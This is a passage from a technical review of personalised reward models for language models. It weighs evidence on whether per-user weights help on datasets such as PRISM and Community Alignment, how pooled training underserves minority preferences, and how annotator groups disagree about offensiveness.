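Wojtowicz and colleagues applied the same procedure to chatbot replies but did not test it on users. Fifteen named dimensions, including conciseness, clarity and depth, captured only 6% of the variation between replies, compared with 14–17% for dilemmas, films and wines. Much of the rest may be variation that nobody cares about, such as the topic. But some could be a rhythm or manner that readers respond to but can't describe, and that neither they nor a language model listing reasons would name.

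*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a compromise that adds an unnamed channel alongside the named concepts. Training removes information about the named concepts from this channel and encourages the model to rely on those concepts where it can. When developers simply add handwritten features to learned ones, an unnamed feature may still penalize condescension after a user sets the weight on condescension to zero. This training, if it works, prevents that. Users still can't easily correct what remains in the unnamed channel, because they can't say what to change.

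## Whether individual weights improve predictions for real people

Personal weights, whether on named criteria or learned features, are worth fitting only if they predict a person's choices better than one set of weights for everybody. LoRe and similar methods, which give each user their own weights on shared reward features, can easily do this for simulated users. The gains are much smaller with real people, and in November 2026 Eldagla and colleagues found no reliable gain in two large public datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment.

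### What the two datasets contain

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), researchers recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers, including samples matched to the British and US censuses. According to the Oxford Internet Institute, participants came from 75 countries. They answered a survey about how they used language models and which behaviours mattered to them, then held live conversations with over 20 models and rated the replies. The researchers sought out controversial and value-laden topics and gave no guidelines on what makes a reply good.

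There are about 8,000 conversations, or between five and six per person. People rate replies from 1 to 100, and software turns the ratings into comparisons. If someone scores four replies 80, 60, 55 and 20, the software can form six pairs, but all six concern the same prompt and follow from just three score differences. After setting aside half of each person's conversations for testing, Bose and colleagues had fewer than four training examples per person.

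Community Alignment grew out of a study of 15,000 people in five countries. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, found that people's preferences varied substantially more than the replies of 21 leading language models. People can't choose a kind of reply they aren't shown, so the researchers changed how they sampled the candidate replies and collected almost 200,000 comparisons in several languages. Eldagla and colleagues used the English comparisons of 200 people, who supplied a median of 225 pairs each.

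### Why simulated users are an easier test

Many papers on personal weights also test them on PersonalLLM, a dataset in which ten public reward models score eight replies to each prompt. Each simulated user is a random set of weights on those ten scores. LoRe fits the same kind of weighted sum, so some choice of features and weights describes every user perfectly. The simulated users also never make mistakes. Bose and colleagues compared only the replies each user scored highest and lowest, which are the easiest pairs to tell apart.

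The new users in this test have much the same tastes as the training users. In the setting that Bose and colleagues call "very diverse", nearly all of a user's weight falls on one of the ten reward models. About 100 of the 1,000 training users share each of these ten tastes, so a new user's nine answers only have to show which of the ten that user has. LoRe correctly predicted 93.3% of new users' choices in this setting, compared with 86.4% for one shared model.

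Tests on constructed users can identify methods that fail to learn personal tastes even under ideal conditions, but they can't show whether real people have tastes of this kind or whether a few answers are enough to infer them. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) still relies entirely on constructed users, from PersonalLLM and from two datasets whose users each care about a different aspect of quality.

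### Splitting each user's weights in two

When a personalised model predicts well, the credit may belong to what it learned about everyone. Eldagla and colleagues developed Reward Basis Decomposition to separate the two. It writes user u's reward as

rᵤ(x, y) = e(x, y) · V(w̄ + δᵤ)

Here e is the list of 4,096 numbers that an existing reward model, Skywork, uses to represent a prompt and reply. The table V defines K reward features, w̄ contains the population's weights on them, and δᵤ contains the adjustments added to those weights for user u. If w̄ is (1.0, 0.5) and δᵤ is (−0.2, 0.6), the user's weights are (0.8, 1.1). Setting every δᵤ to zero gives everyone the weights (1.0, 0.5), and the resulting change in accuracy measures how much the personal adjustments contribute.

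The software learns V, w̄ and all the δᵤ together, with one penalty on large population rewards and another on large personal rewards. The researchers chose the penalty strengths using validation data and tested models with between 1 and 20 features, training each five times.

On Community Alignment, the full model correctly predicted about 67% of held-out choices, 3 percentage points more than Skywork alone. Removing the personal part changed accuracy by −0.0007 ± 0.0019, or about six of the 9,010 test comparisons, so the improvement came entirely from weights shared by all users. The ± figure covers variation between training runs and doesn't include the uncertainty from studying only 200 people.

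The personal part made no clear difference at any of the nine penalty strengths the researchers tried. One of these was no penalty, which tests whether a strong penalty had produced the result by keeping the personal parts close to zero. The personal part also made no clear difference for the 141 people with at least 200 comparisons, or for the 37 with at least 250.

They then fitted the model to 140 people and adapted it to the other 60 by freezing V and w̄ and learning only a new δᵤ for each person.

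| Comparisons from each new user | Population weights only | With personal weights | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

Personal weights never predicted real people's answers better than the population's weights did, and were still slightly behind after 50 answers. With few comparisons, they probably fitted noise in the answers. For Barreto and colleagues' simulated users, personal weights were ahead after ten answers.

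The evidence from PRISM is more limited but supports the same conclusion. The researchers scored each person's test choices with that person's own reward and with the reward fitted to a randomly chosen other person. The difference was about zero on both datasets.

### Planting tastes that the method should find

A method that can't detect personal tastes would give the same results, so Eldagla and colleagues also tested theirs on tastes they had planted. One test used the 60 simulated users from their comparison with LoRe, all of whom judged the same pool of replies. At least two users disagreed about which reply they preferred in 37% of the distinct pairs. On one split of these data, a single reward for everyone predicted 52% of choices correctly, and each user's own reward predicted 91%. Over four runs, a user's own reward was on average 40 percentage points more accurate than another user's.

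They also added artificial preferences to the real PRISM data. They divided people into two groups, assigned the groups opposite preferences along one direction in Skywork's representation, and altered the pairs to match. With 15 comparisons per person, test accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. PRISM therefore has enough comparisons per person to reveal a strong preference.

But the planted taste was very strong. Even the weakest version reported was half as large as the typical overall difference between two replies. If real differences were spread evenly over all 4,096 coordinates, each coordinate would account for 1/64 of the total length, so the planted signal would be 32 times as large as an ordinary difference along one direction. Real representations are less even, but a taste for slightly more formal replies could still be much harder to find. There were also only two groups, whereas real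 people may differ in many ways at once.

A learned reward can predict choices well and still describe the individual poorly. Even among simulated users, the method has trouble with finer distinctions. For about half of them, the learned reward most resembled the taste planted in a different user.

### A formatting clue in LoRe's released code

In their April 2025 paper, Bose and colleagues reported a large gain on PRISM. LoRe predicted 71.0% of new users' choices and a single shared model 61.0%, although each new user supplied fewer than four examples on average. When Eldagla and colleagues ran the public code, they found that it formatted the two replies differently. It stored the chosen reply as ordinary text and the rejected one as a list, so the language model received something like this:

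| Reply | Text given to the model |
|---|---|
| Chosen | Paris is the capital. |
| Rejected | ['Lyon is the capital.'] |

The brackets and quotation marks identified the rejected reply in every pair, including the test pairs, so a model could get nearly everything right without learning anything about preferences. Accuracy was about 98% with this flaw. After Eldagla and colleagues formatted both replies as text and discarded 151 conversation turns that had no rejected reply, accuracy fell to about 59%, no better than Skywork without any training on these people.

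They also corrected a second error. LoRe's code was meant to use Skywork's final scoring layer as its reference, but it loaded part of an internal layer instead. This may be why a Skywork reward model predicted only 57.3% of new Reddit users' choices in Bose and colleagues' paper but 62.6% in Cai and colleagues' later tests. The lower reference score would make any method compared with it look better.

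Eldagla and colleagues say that LoRe's developers, Bose and colleagues, confirmed privately that the preprocessing bug had affected their published accuracies. Bose and colleagues do not appear to have corrected them publicly. The bug also doesn't fully explain the April 2025 figures. Using the formatting, both models should have scored close to 98%, but the reported accuracies were 71.0% with personal weights and 61.0% for the shared model. The experiments may have used a different version of the code. Until someone reproduces the 10-point gain with correctly formatted data, it is not good evidence for personal weights.

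Later papers that report gains on PRISM probably did not have this flaw, because their accuracies are far too low for that. The table compares results for new users. In the Reddit data, users compare summaries, and each earlier user provides 150 comparisons for training.

| Data | Tested by | One model for everyone | LoRe | The testers' own new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Bose and colleagues | 61.0% | 71.0% | LoRe |
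| PRISM | Cai and colleagues | 64.2% | 63.1% | 64.9% |
| PRISM | Lee and colleagues | 60.2% | 59.7% | 61.6% |
| Reddit | Bose and colleagues | 64.3% | 66.7% | LoRe |
| Reddit | Cai and colleagues | 68.2% | 68.8% | 69.5% |
| Reddit | Lee and colleagues | 60.4% | 61.0% | 62.4% |

In both later papers, LoRe did slightly worse than the shared model on PRISM and 0.6 points better on Reddit.

### The best evidence for a gain

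The Reddit results are the most consistent evidence that personal weights help predict which texts real people prefer. Every personalised method in the table beat the shared model there, by 0.6 to 2.4 points. But the data come from only 40 annotators, each of whom labelled thousands of pairs. Every experiment split the same 40 people into 20 earlier users and 20 new ones, so repeating it with different splits can't show whether the gain would hold for other people.

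Beating a shared model also doesn't prove that the personal weights caused the improvement, because the methods differ in other ways. When Lee and colleagues trained VRF without its adjustment for disagreement between features, accuracy for new PRISM users fell from 61.6% to 58.1%, below the shared model's 60.2%. Cai and colleagues' Meta Reward Modeling also learns its shared features differently from the model it is compared with. A better control would be to give each user someone else's weights and see whether predictions get worse.

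*Rethinking Personalized Generation* (Ma, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) tested personalised methods on data from Amazon, Yelp and Google reviewers. A language model read a written profile of each reviewer's tastes and wrote 64 explanations of why a product or place would suit them. Each method then picked one explanation, and the researchers measured how closely its wording matched what the reviewer had written. The personalised methods could learn from up to eight of the reviewer's earlier reviews. The researchers' own ranking model used the profile but no comparisons from that person.

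| Overlap with the reviewer's own text | Amazon | Yelp | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPO, which reads a user's labelled examples | 0.2690 | 0.1957 | 0.1743 |
| Ranking model without personal comparisons | 0.2641 | 0.1906 | 0.1685 |
| Variational preference learning | 0.2628 | 0.1916 | 0.1697 |
| LoRe | 0.2503 | 0.1798 | 0.1544 |

GPO scored highest on all three sites, about 0.005 above the ranking model. But when the researchers replaced each user's fitted weights or examples with another user's, no trained method's score changed by more than 0.0008. GPO was apparently better at judging explanations in general, and information about the individual user added almost nothing.

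Ma and colleagues point out that the language model had already seen the reviewer's profile, so all 64 explanations were personalised before any method chose between them. This leaves little for personal weights to add, and the same weights might matter more with less tailored candidates. The software also counted whichever explanation overlapped more with a reviewer's writing as the preferred one. Reviewers never made the choice themselves, so this measure could miss someone who would rather read something different from what they write.

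Personal weights have a clearer benefit in predicting how people judge the similarity of faces. In Higashi's analysis, personal weights raised accuracy by about 6 points with only 20 answers from a real person. This result doesn't show that people's tastes in text differ as much.

### Why the gain might be missing

Most personalised methods may have failed on PRISM because people gave too few answers. Cai and colleagues offer this explanation, and use it to explain the better results on Reddit, where new users supplied 50 comparisons. It is less convincing for Community Alignment, where even people with at least 250 comparisons gained nothing. More answers might still help if people's tastes depend on the topic, because 250 comparisons spread over many topics leave only a few for each. Some tests use far fewer comparisons per person. *PerSPL* (2026) uses 25 labelled comparisons from each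 earlier user of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, and 12 from each new one.

Skywork's representation may also lack the features people disagree about. Skywork was trained to predict preferences in general, and Eldagla and colleagues kept its representation frozen. If two replies differ only in a kind of humour that some people enjoy and others dislike, recording the difference would do little to help such a model predict general preferences. Barreto and colleagues gave the same explanation when a shared model's internal features failed to predict their simulated users' tastes. The planted tastes can't test this explanation because Eldagla and colleagues defined them within Skywork's representation, so the method was sure to have access to them. Repeating the analysis with a language model trained on the individual raters' choices would be a better test.

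Alternatively, the replies may have given people little to disagree about. Zhang and colleagues found that the usual ways of collecting comparisons fail to capture the diversity of people's preferences even along two of the most salient dimensions. If all the replies to a political question are equally cautious, a participant who wants a blunt answer can't choose one. Many PRISM ratings may therefore reflect small differences between replies. *PEARL* (2026) kept only 18.5% of PRISM's interactions after requiring four replies and a gap of more than 0.3 between ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. The figure combines both conditions, so it doesn't show how many interactions were near-ties.

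PRISM's participants also held their own conversations, so two people rarely judged the same replies, and their disagreements are hard to observe directly. Community Alignment was designed to offer more varied replies, so its null result is harder to explain this way. But Eldagla and colleagues used only the English part, which may have left out many of the differences between countries that the dataset was meant to capture.

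Finally, people may agree about most of these choices. Eldagla and colleagues divided 941 Community Alignment participants into two halves and fitted population weights to each. Weights from one half predicted 67.0% of the other half's choices, almost the same as the 67.2% from that half's own weights. But weights learned from a different dataset, PRISM, predicted only 59.8% of choices on Community Alignment, compared with 63.6% for Skywork without any adjustment. Even population weights may therefore depend on who took part and what they were asked.

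Two large random groups can agree even when the individuals in them disagree, because both groups can contain the same mixture of tastes. When a model is 67% accurate, the remaining 33% includes inconsistent choices and shared tastes that the model has yet to learn, as well as any personal differences. In *PEBS* (2026), a shared reward model with 7 billion parameters predicted 64.0% of choices by 278 new PRISM users, about 3 points more than a version with 0.5 billion. That gain required no information about the individuals, and it was larger than the gain from personalisation in either of the later PRISM comparisons.

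Eldagla and colleagues state that their results do not rule out individual preferences that are weaker than the planted ones or take another form. To measure how much individual weights could improve predictions, researchers could have many people judge the same varied pairs and ask each person to judge some of them twice. How often people reverse their own choices limits how well any model can predict them. Individual weights could capture disagreements between people who each repeat their choice.

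## How sharing treats people with uncommon preferences

A model can predict most people's choices well and still predict a small group's choices poorly. Training on pooled comparisons reduces the total error, and common preferences account for most of that total. Personal weights don't remove the problem, because they can only scale features the model has learned.

### Why training favours common preferences

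User C minds a mug only when it is above the keyboard. Without a feature for that, the robot can only guess between paths P and R, and its loss is 0.69. With the feature, the average loss falls by 0.60, to 0.09. If two users in 100 are like C, everyone answers one comparison, and the model has room for one more feature, C's feature would reduce the total loss by 1.2. A refinement that reduces the loss by only 0.02 for each of the other 98 users would reduce the total by almost 2.0, so training favours the refinement. A longer list of features reduces this competition, but the robot still has few examples from which to learn what C cares about.

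*Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2025) proves a version of this for recommendation systems, from which LoRe took its shared features. In the paper's model, a majority and a minority like completely different items, and the system keeps only the strongest patterns in a table of ratings. Suppose 90 users rate the same ten popular items 1, another 10 users rate the same ten niche items 1, and all other ratings are 0. The strength of each pattern, its singular value, is √(90 × 10) = 30 for the majority and √(10 × 10) = 10 for the minority. A system that drops every pattern weaker than 20 predicts a rating of 0 for all the niche items, so it recommends popular items to everyone.

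Fedorova and colleagues also trained a language model to recommend books from readers' Goodreads histories. It mostly recommended popular books to readers who preferred niche ones. When the researchers added niche books to many mainstream readers' shelves in the data, recommendations for the niche readers improved and overall accuracy hardly changed. The model could therefore serve both groups once niche books appeared often enough in its data.

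*The Price of Fair PCA* (2018) finds that principal component analysis, a standard way to summarise data with a few features, can fit one group worse than another even when the two groups are the same size. This can happen when one group varies more, because features that describe that group then reduce the total error more than features that describe the other.

### One reward for two groups

The effect is easiest to measure when users have no personal parameters. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) trained a single reward model on two simulated groups with different tastes and varied the groups' relative sizes. The last column below weights each group's accuracy by its size.

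| Majority to minority | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Accuracy over all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

Accuracy over all users is almost the same at 10:1 as at 1:1, but accuracy for minority users is 28 points lower at 10:1. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would miss this drop.

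Collecting more comparisons in the same proportions would not help. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that, even with unlimited data, the distance between the single reward's parameters and those of a group's own reward is at least

ε(1 − η) / 4D

Here η is the group's share of the population, ε measures how distinctive its preferences are, and D limits the size of the numbers that represent a reply. Reducing a group's share from 50% to 10% raises this minimum by 80%.

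MaxMin-RLHF learns a separate reward for each group, sorting users into groups by their choices much as PREC does. It then trains one language model for everybody, at each step trying to raise the reward of whichever group is worst off. In one test, GPT-4 compared the trained model with the original on behalf of each group. MaxMin-RLHF won 57.5% of comparisons for one group and 60.0% for the other. Training on a single reward gave 56.0% and 52.0% when the groups were equal in size, and 55.1% and 45.1% when the ratio was 10:1. But MaxMin-RLHF had learned its rewards from two equal groups, so this test doesn't show how well it works when the minority is small.

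### Accuracy gaps in personalised models

In *PAFO*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) tested whether personalised reward models avoid these gaps. They used PersonalLLM to simulate 100 users, each with 20 comparisons for training and 20 for testing. For each user, they calculated a support rate, the average share of other users who would make the same choices. They defined the minority as the 15 users with the lowest support rates.

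The second dataset, DSP, contains replies to the same prompts in five styles. Of 500 simulated users, 60% always preferred the academic style and 25% the business style. In the minority, 5% of users preferred the entertaining style, 5% the literary style and 5% the ordinary style.

| Method | PersonalLLM, minority | PersonalLLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
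| Variational preference learning | 50.3% | 86.7% | 30.9% | 77.2% |
| GPO | 34.0% | 88.8% | 33.7% | 78.2% |
| P-RLHF | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| P-RLHF with extra weight on minority data | 73.3% | 90.1% | 72.7% | 76.4% |
| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

Variational preference learning, which infers a hidden description of each user, was no better than guessing for the minority on PersonalLLM and much worse than guessing on DSP. We would expect the DSP result from a model that ignores who is choosing. Each pair contains a minority user's favourite style and one of the other four, two of which (academic and business) are the majority's favourites. A model that always ranks those two first and guesses between the rest is right 25% of the time for minority users.

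Not every shared model fails this way. P-RLHF, which adds a learned code for each user to the language model's input, reached about 70% for the minority on both datasets. Variational preference learning scored much like the single model. Its decoder may have ignored the hidden description, as Kim and Kim found in other experiments, but Zhao and colleagues did not test for this. P-RLHF's remaining gaps, 19 points on PersonalLLM and 9 on DSP, are better evidence of what happens when personalisation works.

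### Specialists for each group, then one model

PAFO starts from P-RLHF and tries to help the minority without harming the majority. It works in four steps:

1. It trains one personalised model on everyone's comparisons. The input includes the user's code and some replies that the user liked earlier. The majority supplies most of the data, so this model serves as the majority's specialist.
2. For each minority group, it copies this model and continues training the copy on that group's comparisons alone.
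3. It copies one of the minority specialists to start the final model, which it trains on everyone's comparisons. For each comparison, the specialist for that user's group supplies a target probability. If the specialist scores the chosen reply 1.5 higher than the other, the target is σ(1.5) = 0.82.
4. It adjusts the final model to minimise αL_choices + (1 − α)L_targets. The first loss compares its predictions with users' actual choices, and the second compares them with the specialists' probabilities.

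The third step is a form of distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce the outputs of others. PAFO needs group labels to choose the right specialist during training, but the final model works without them.

In one example from DSP, the user likes literary replies. The question is what a successful job hunt requires, and one candidate reply rhymes. P-RLHF's scores imply a 2% chance that this user prefers the rhyming reply, and PAFO's imply 66%.

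Over all minority users, PAFO beat P-RLHF by almost 5 points in both datasets. The specialists were much more accurate for the minority, reaching 86.7% on PersonalLLM and 82.7% on DSP. So the minority's comparisons contained enough information to learn their tastes, and PAFO achieved only about a third of the available improvement. The specialists can't replace PAFO, because their accuracy for the majority fell to 74.5% on PersonalLLM and 49.4% on DSP.

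Giving minority comparisons extra weight is simpler than PAFO and achieved part of its gain: 3 points on both datasets, although the majority lost 2 points on DSP. Zhao and colleagues tried weights of only 1.1 to 1.3, while a minority of 15% would need a weight of 5.7 to have as much influence as the majority.

### Does no group lose?

Zhao and colleagues aim for a Pareto improvement, meaning that at least one group gains and none loses. On DSP, PAFO's accuracy for the majority was 78.72%, against 78.76% for the single model. This is strictly a loss, but if each user had 20 comparisons in the test, it amounts to about four of 8,500, which is too few to matter. PAFO's majority accuracy was 0.32 points higher than P-RLHF's.

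The averages could hide a larger loss. DSP's majority combines users who want academic replies with users who want business ones, so a gain for the larger group could offset a fall for the smaller. The mathematical argument doesn't rule this out. It assumes that a group's specialist always assigns the user's actual choice at least as high a probability as the final model does, which training cannot guarantee.

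On PersonalLLM, PAFO weakened the link between a user's accuracy and how common their preferences are, but did not break it, as Zhao and colleagues conclude it does. A user with 10 points less support had about 5.2 points lower accuracy with P-RLHF and 4.2 points lower with PAFO. Zhao and colleagues tested only users who were in the training data, so it is unclear how PAFO would serve a new user with uncommon preferences.

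### What a small group can gain from everyone's data

Separate models need enough data from each group. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeated the film-review test from the MaxMin-RLHF work, in which the majority wants positive reviews and the minority wants concise ones. It found that under MaxMin-RLHF, the minority's results came close to the majority's only once the minority share reached about 20%.

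Their alternative keeps the max-min objective but builds each group's reward from shared features. Group u's parameters are θᵤ = Bwᵤ. Everyone's comparisons help determine B, while the weights wᵤ are specific to the group. As in LoRe, the weights are non-negative and sum to 1.

Mukherjee and colleagues compare bounds on the error in θᵤ. Leaving out constants and a small correction, they are

separate models: √(d/Nᵤ)  shared features: √(d/N)

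where d is the number of coordinates that describe a reply, Nᵤ is the number of comparisons from the group and N is the number from everyone. For a group that supplies 1% of the data, the bound for shared features is ten times smaller. For a group that supplies 20%, it is 2.2 times smaller.

The second bound is too strong to be correct. It implies that a developer could learn the weights of a group that had answered no questions, provided that other groups had answered enough. The proof adds up the errors of all the groups and then replaces them with the error of a single group, which is valid only if the errors are equal.

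Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, had already derived a more plausible bound for almost the same model. One part of the bound shrinks as anyone adds data, and the other shrinks only with the user's own data. They also prove that no method can avoid an error of order √(k/n) in the worst case, where k is the number of shared features and n is the number of comparisons from that user. Sharing still helps a lot because k is usually far smaller than d, but every group must provide enough answers to fit its own weights.

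The experiments in *SharedRep-RLHF* support this more modest case. In a new film-review test, the majority wanted concise text, while the minority gave 70% of the weight to positive sentiment and 30% to conciseness. In a mathematics test, both groups gave 20% of the weight to correct answers. The majority gave the other 80% to brevity, while the minority gave it to detailed, step-by-step explanation. The table shows the minority's average score.

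| Minority share | Reviews, separate rewards | Reviews, shared features | Mathematics, separate rewards | Mathematics, shared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not reported | not reported | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Training on the groups' true rewards gave the minority scores of 0.808 for reviews and 0.415 for mathematics. Sharing helped at every minority size in the review test, but in mathematics separate rewards were better once the minority reached 15%. The mathematics scores don't rise steadily as the minority grows under either method, so differences between training runs may explain some of the changes.

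A third test used ordinary dialogue. The majority cared mostly about harmlessness and the minority only about helpfulness. With a minority of 1%, sharing raised the minority's score from −0.038 to 0.017 but lowered the majority's from −0.119 to −0.329. The majority was the worse-off group, so sharing did worse even by the max-min objective.

### Rare weights and rare features

A minority can benefit from the majority's data without agreeing with the majority. In the mathematics test, one group wanted brief answers and the other wanted long explanations, but both preferences depend partly on length. The majority's choices can teach the model to recognise length, and the minority then needs only a different weight. (With LoRe's sign constraint, this takes separate features for brevity and length.)

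User C's choices depend on whether the mug is over the keys, but A's and B's never do, so even a million comparisons from people like A and B would not teach the robot that feature. The minority in DSP has a similar problem, because comparisons from users who always want academic replies do not teach the model to distinguish literary replies from entertaining ones.

Tian, Gu and Feng (2023), in *Learning from Similar Linear Representations*, include both situations in one formula. They consider T people with n examples each. A reply has p coordinates, and each person's preferences depend on r features that resemble the shared ones but may not match them exactly. Apart from constants and logarithms, the error with sharing is

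√(pr/(nT)) + √(r/n) + h

The first term is the error in the shared features, which falls as more people take part. The second is the error in a person's own weights, which falls only as that person answers more questions. The last term, h, is the largest mismatch between anyone's features and the shared ones. It ranges from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for someone who relies on a feature that the shared set lacks entirely, and more data from other people does not reduce it. Learning each person separately gives an error of √(p/n).

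The following table uses p = 100, r = 4 and T = 100.

| Examples per person | Error when learning separately | Error with sharing | Sharing is better if h is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.40 + h | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.13 + h | 0.19 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.04 + h | 0.06 |

With 100 examples each, sharing even a fairly poor set of features is better than sharing none, but with 10,000, a small mismatch can make sharing worse than learning separately. This fits the earlier results in which separate models overtook shared ones as people gave more answers. Tian and colleagues also give methods that let a person's features differ from the shared ones when the data justify it. These methods do no worse than learning separately, up to a constant factor. They can't make up for the lack of data when someone has a rare feature and has given only a few answers, a case where learning separately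 is also inaccurate.

Park and colleagues' theory avoids the problem by assuming that users' weights are spread fairly evenly over all the shared features. With 1,000 users and 10 features, each feature needs a total squared weight of about 100, up to a constant factor. If only 10 people care about a feature, each with a weight of 1, its total is 10, so the guarantee that pooling works weakens or disappears for those people.

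The formula suggests a test that has not been run on either PAFO or SharedRep-RLHF. Researchers could learn features from the majority alone, freeze them, and fit a minority user's weights to increasing numbers of that user's comparisons. If accuracy levels off below that of a model trained on the minority, the features are missing something. If accuracy reaches that model's level, the user only needed to provide more comparisons.

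### Finding the minority among real people

In all three sets of reward-model experiments, the experimenters simulated the groups and decided who belonged to each. Real users don't have group labels. MaxMin-RLHF's clustering did recover the groups after four rounds, but each user had one of two clearly different tastes. PAFO beat P-RLHF whether Zhao and colleagues counted 10%, 15% or 20% of users as the minority, but they acknowledge that they did not have people check the results.

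Evidence from real people is limited. *P-GenRM* (2026) tests a personalised reward model on PRISM, whose users it sorts into clusters of very unequal size. Accuracy was 65.32% over all comparisons and 65.21% when every cluster counted equally, so small clusters did about as well as large ones on average. But the method created the clusters itself and may have put people with unusual tastes in the wrong ones. Eldagla and colleagues also found no sign that personal weights help on PRISM, and if its users mostly agree, we would expect similar accuracy across clusters.

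*When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025) classifies users as minority users if the majority's vote matches their choices less than half the time. This method doesn't require clustering, but it can mistake careless users for users with uncommon preferences. Someone who answered 20 questions at random would have about a 40% chance of agreeing with the majority on fewer than half of them. The paper therefore also measures how consistently each user answers.

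## When groups mean different things by the same concept

Suppose a company pays one group of people to label comments as offensive, trains a scorer on their labels, and lets every user put a personal weight on the score. Users can choose how much offensiveness matters to them, but the labellers have already decided what it is. The argument that reuse can impose one group's concepts on others has four steps:

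1. Groups that use the same word classify cases differently.
2. Whoever teaches a shared concept fixes its definition.
3. Personal weights can't restore a distinction that the definition lacks.
4. The software therefore mistakes other groups' objections for noise or for different priorities.

User C, who objects to a mug only when it is above the keyboard, shows that steps 3 and 4 can happen to one person. For the argument to apply to groups, their members must disagree about which cases show the concept, not only about how bad those cases are.

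### Strictness and definition

Two people may agree about which of any two comments is worse but disagree about where "offensive" begins. This disagreement matters when a platform has to decide which comments to remove, but much less when software compares comments using a weighted sum of scores. If one person scores every comment a point higher, the extra points cancel in the comparison. If one person's scores are more spread out, a different weight compensates. But if the two people rank the comments in different orders, rescaling can't reconcile them. Researchers can therefore tell a difference in strictness from a difference in definition by checking whether groups rank the same cases in the same order.

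The four annotators for *DisaBench* (2026), a test of whether language models harm disabled people, differed in strictness: their median harmfulness ratings ranged from 2 to 4. They still ranked the categories of harm almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99, but they agreed much less on whether a particular reply was harmful (average Cohen's kappa of 0.31).

When annotators give each post a single label, it is hard to tell whether they disagree about what a concept means or only about how strictly to apply it. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reports that annotators disagreed on 48.7% of 15,383 posts in HateXplain, a hate-speech dataset. In 42.6% of the disputed posts in the test set, they disagreed only on whether to call a post hate speech or merely offensive. These disagreements may reflect a difference in strictness, but different ideas of hate speech could have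 produced the same labels.

*The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (2022) uses Rasch scaling, which estimates each annotator's strictness separately from each comment's severity, meaning how hateful it is. In the simplest form, the chance that an annotator objects to a comment is σ(severity + strictness). This corrects for strict and lenient annotators, but it assumes that they all rank comments in the same order. An annotator who defines hate speech differently shows up only as a poor fit to the model.

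### Offensiveness in 21 countries

*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) collected ratings from 4,309 people from 21 countries in eight world regions. Each person rated 40 English comments from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". At least three people from every region rated each of the 4,554 comments in the dataset. Half the participants received a definition of extremely offensive language, and the rest used their own.

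A companion analysis, *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023), found that average ratings differed significantly for 25 of the 28 pairs of regions. On a scale from 0 to 4, the averages ranged from 0.80 in Oceania and the Sinosphere (which includes China) to 1.19 in Arab countries. However, region explained only 0.7% of the variation in ratings and country 2.9%, while differences between individuals explained 39.5%. The definition narrowed the gaps between regions but did not remove them. It described only the top of the scale, so people still had to decide for themselves what counted as mildly offensive.

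These averages can't show whether regions differ in how strict they are or in how they define offensiveness, but two of the most divisive comments suggest that definitions differ too. One comment blamed feminism for transgender athletes. Raters from Arab countries and North America found it offensive overall, while those from the Indian cultural sphere and sub-Saharan Africa did not. All four groups gave the opposite verdict on a taunt about Trump supporters defending a "child predator Christian". Strictness alone can't explain this, because a stricter region would object to everything that a more lenient region objects to.

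Two comments chosen for their divisiveness are weak evidence, though, especially when one person could change the majority in a region with three raters. The researchers had also picked half the comments from those likely to cause disagreement. Misunderstanding may have added to the differences. People in North America, Oceania and Western Europe said they did not understand 6% of the comments, compared with 2% to 4% elsewhere, so some participants in other regions may have rated English comments they had misread.

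### Beliefs and toxicity ratings

*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), a study of Americans, gives clearer evidence of different definitions. The researchers asked 641 people to rate the same 15 posts: five that were anti-Black, five in African American English, and five that contained swearing but insulted no group. They gave no definition of "offensive" or "racist", and afterwards measured people's beliefs with questionnaires. The table shows how three attitudes correlated with ratings of offensiveness.

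| Attitude | Anti-Black posts | Posts with swearing |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional values | −0.21 | +0.25 |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | +0.17 |
| Belief in "correct" English | −0.15 | +0.11 |

People with traditional values found the anti-Black posts less offensive than other people did, and the swearing more offensive. If the groups differed only in strictness, one group would have rated both as more offensive.

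Annotators with more racist beliefs rated the anti-Black posts as less racist, and this was the strongest correlation (−0.574). Race itself made less difference, with Black annotators giving these posts an average offensiveness of 3.85 out of 5 and white annotators 3.59. When 173 people rated a larger set of 571 posts, those with more racist beliefs again rated anti-Black posts as less racist.

A developer might be able to treat this disagreement as a difference in weights. "Offensive" may combine swearing and prejudice, with traditionalists giving more weight to swearing. A system that scored the two separately could serve both groups, provided people agree on what counts as swearing and what counts as prejudice.

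### Disagreement about reclaimed slurs

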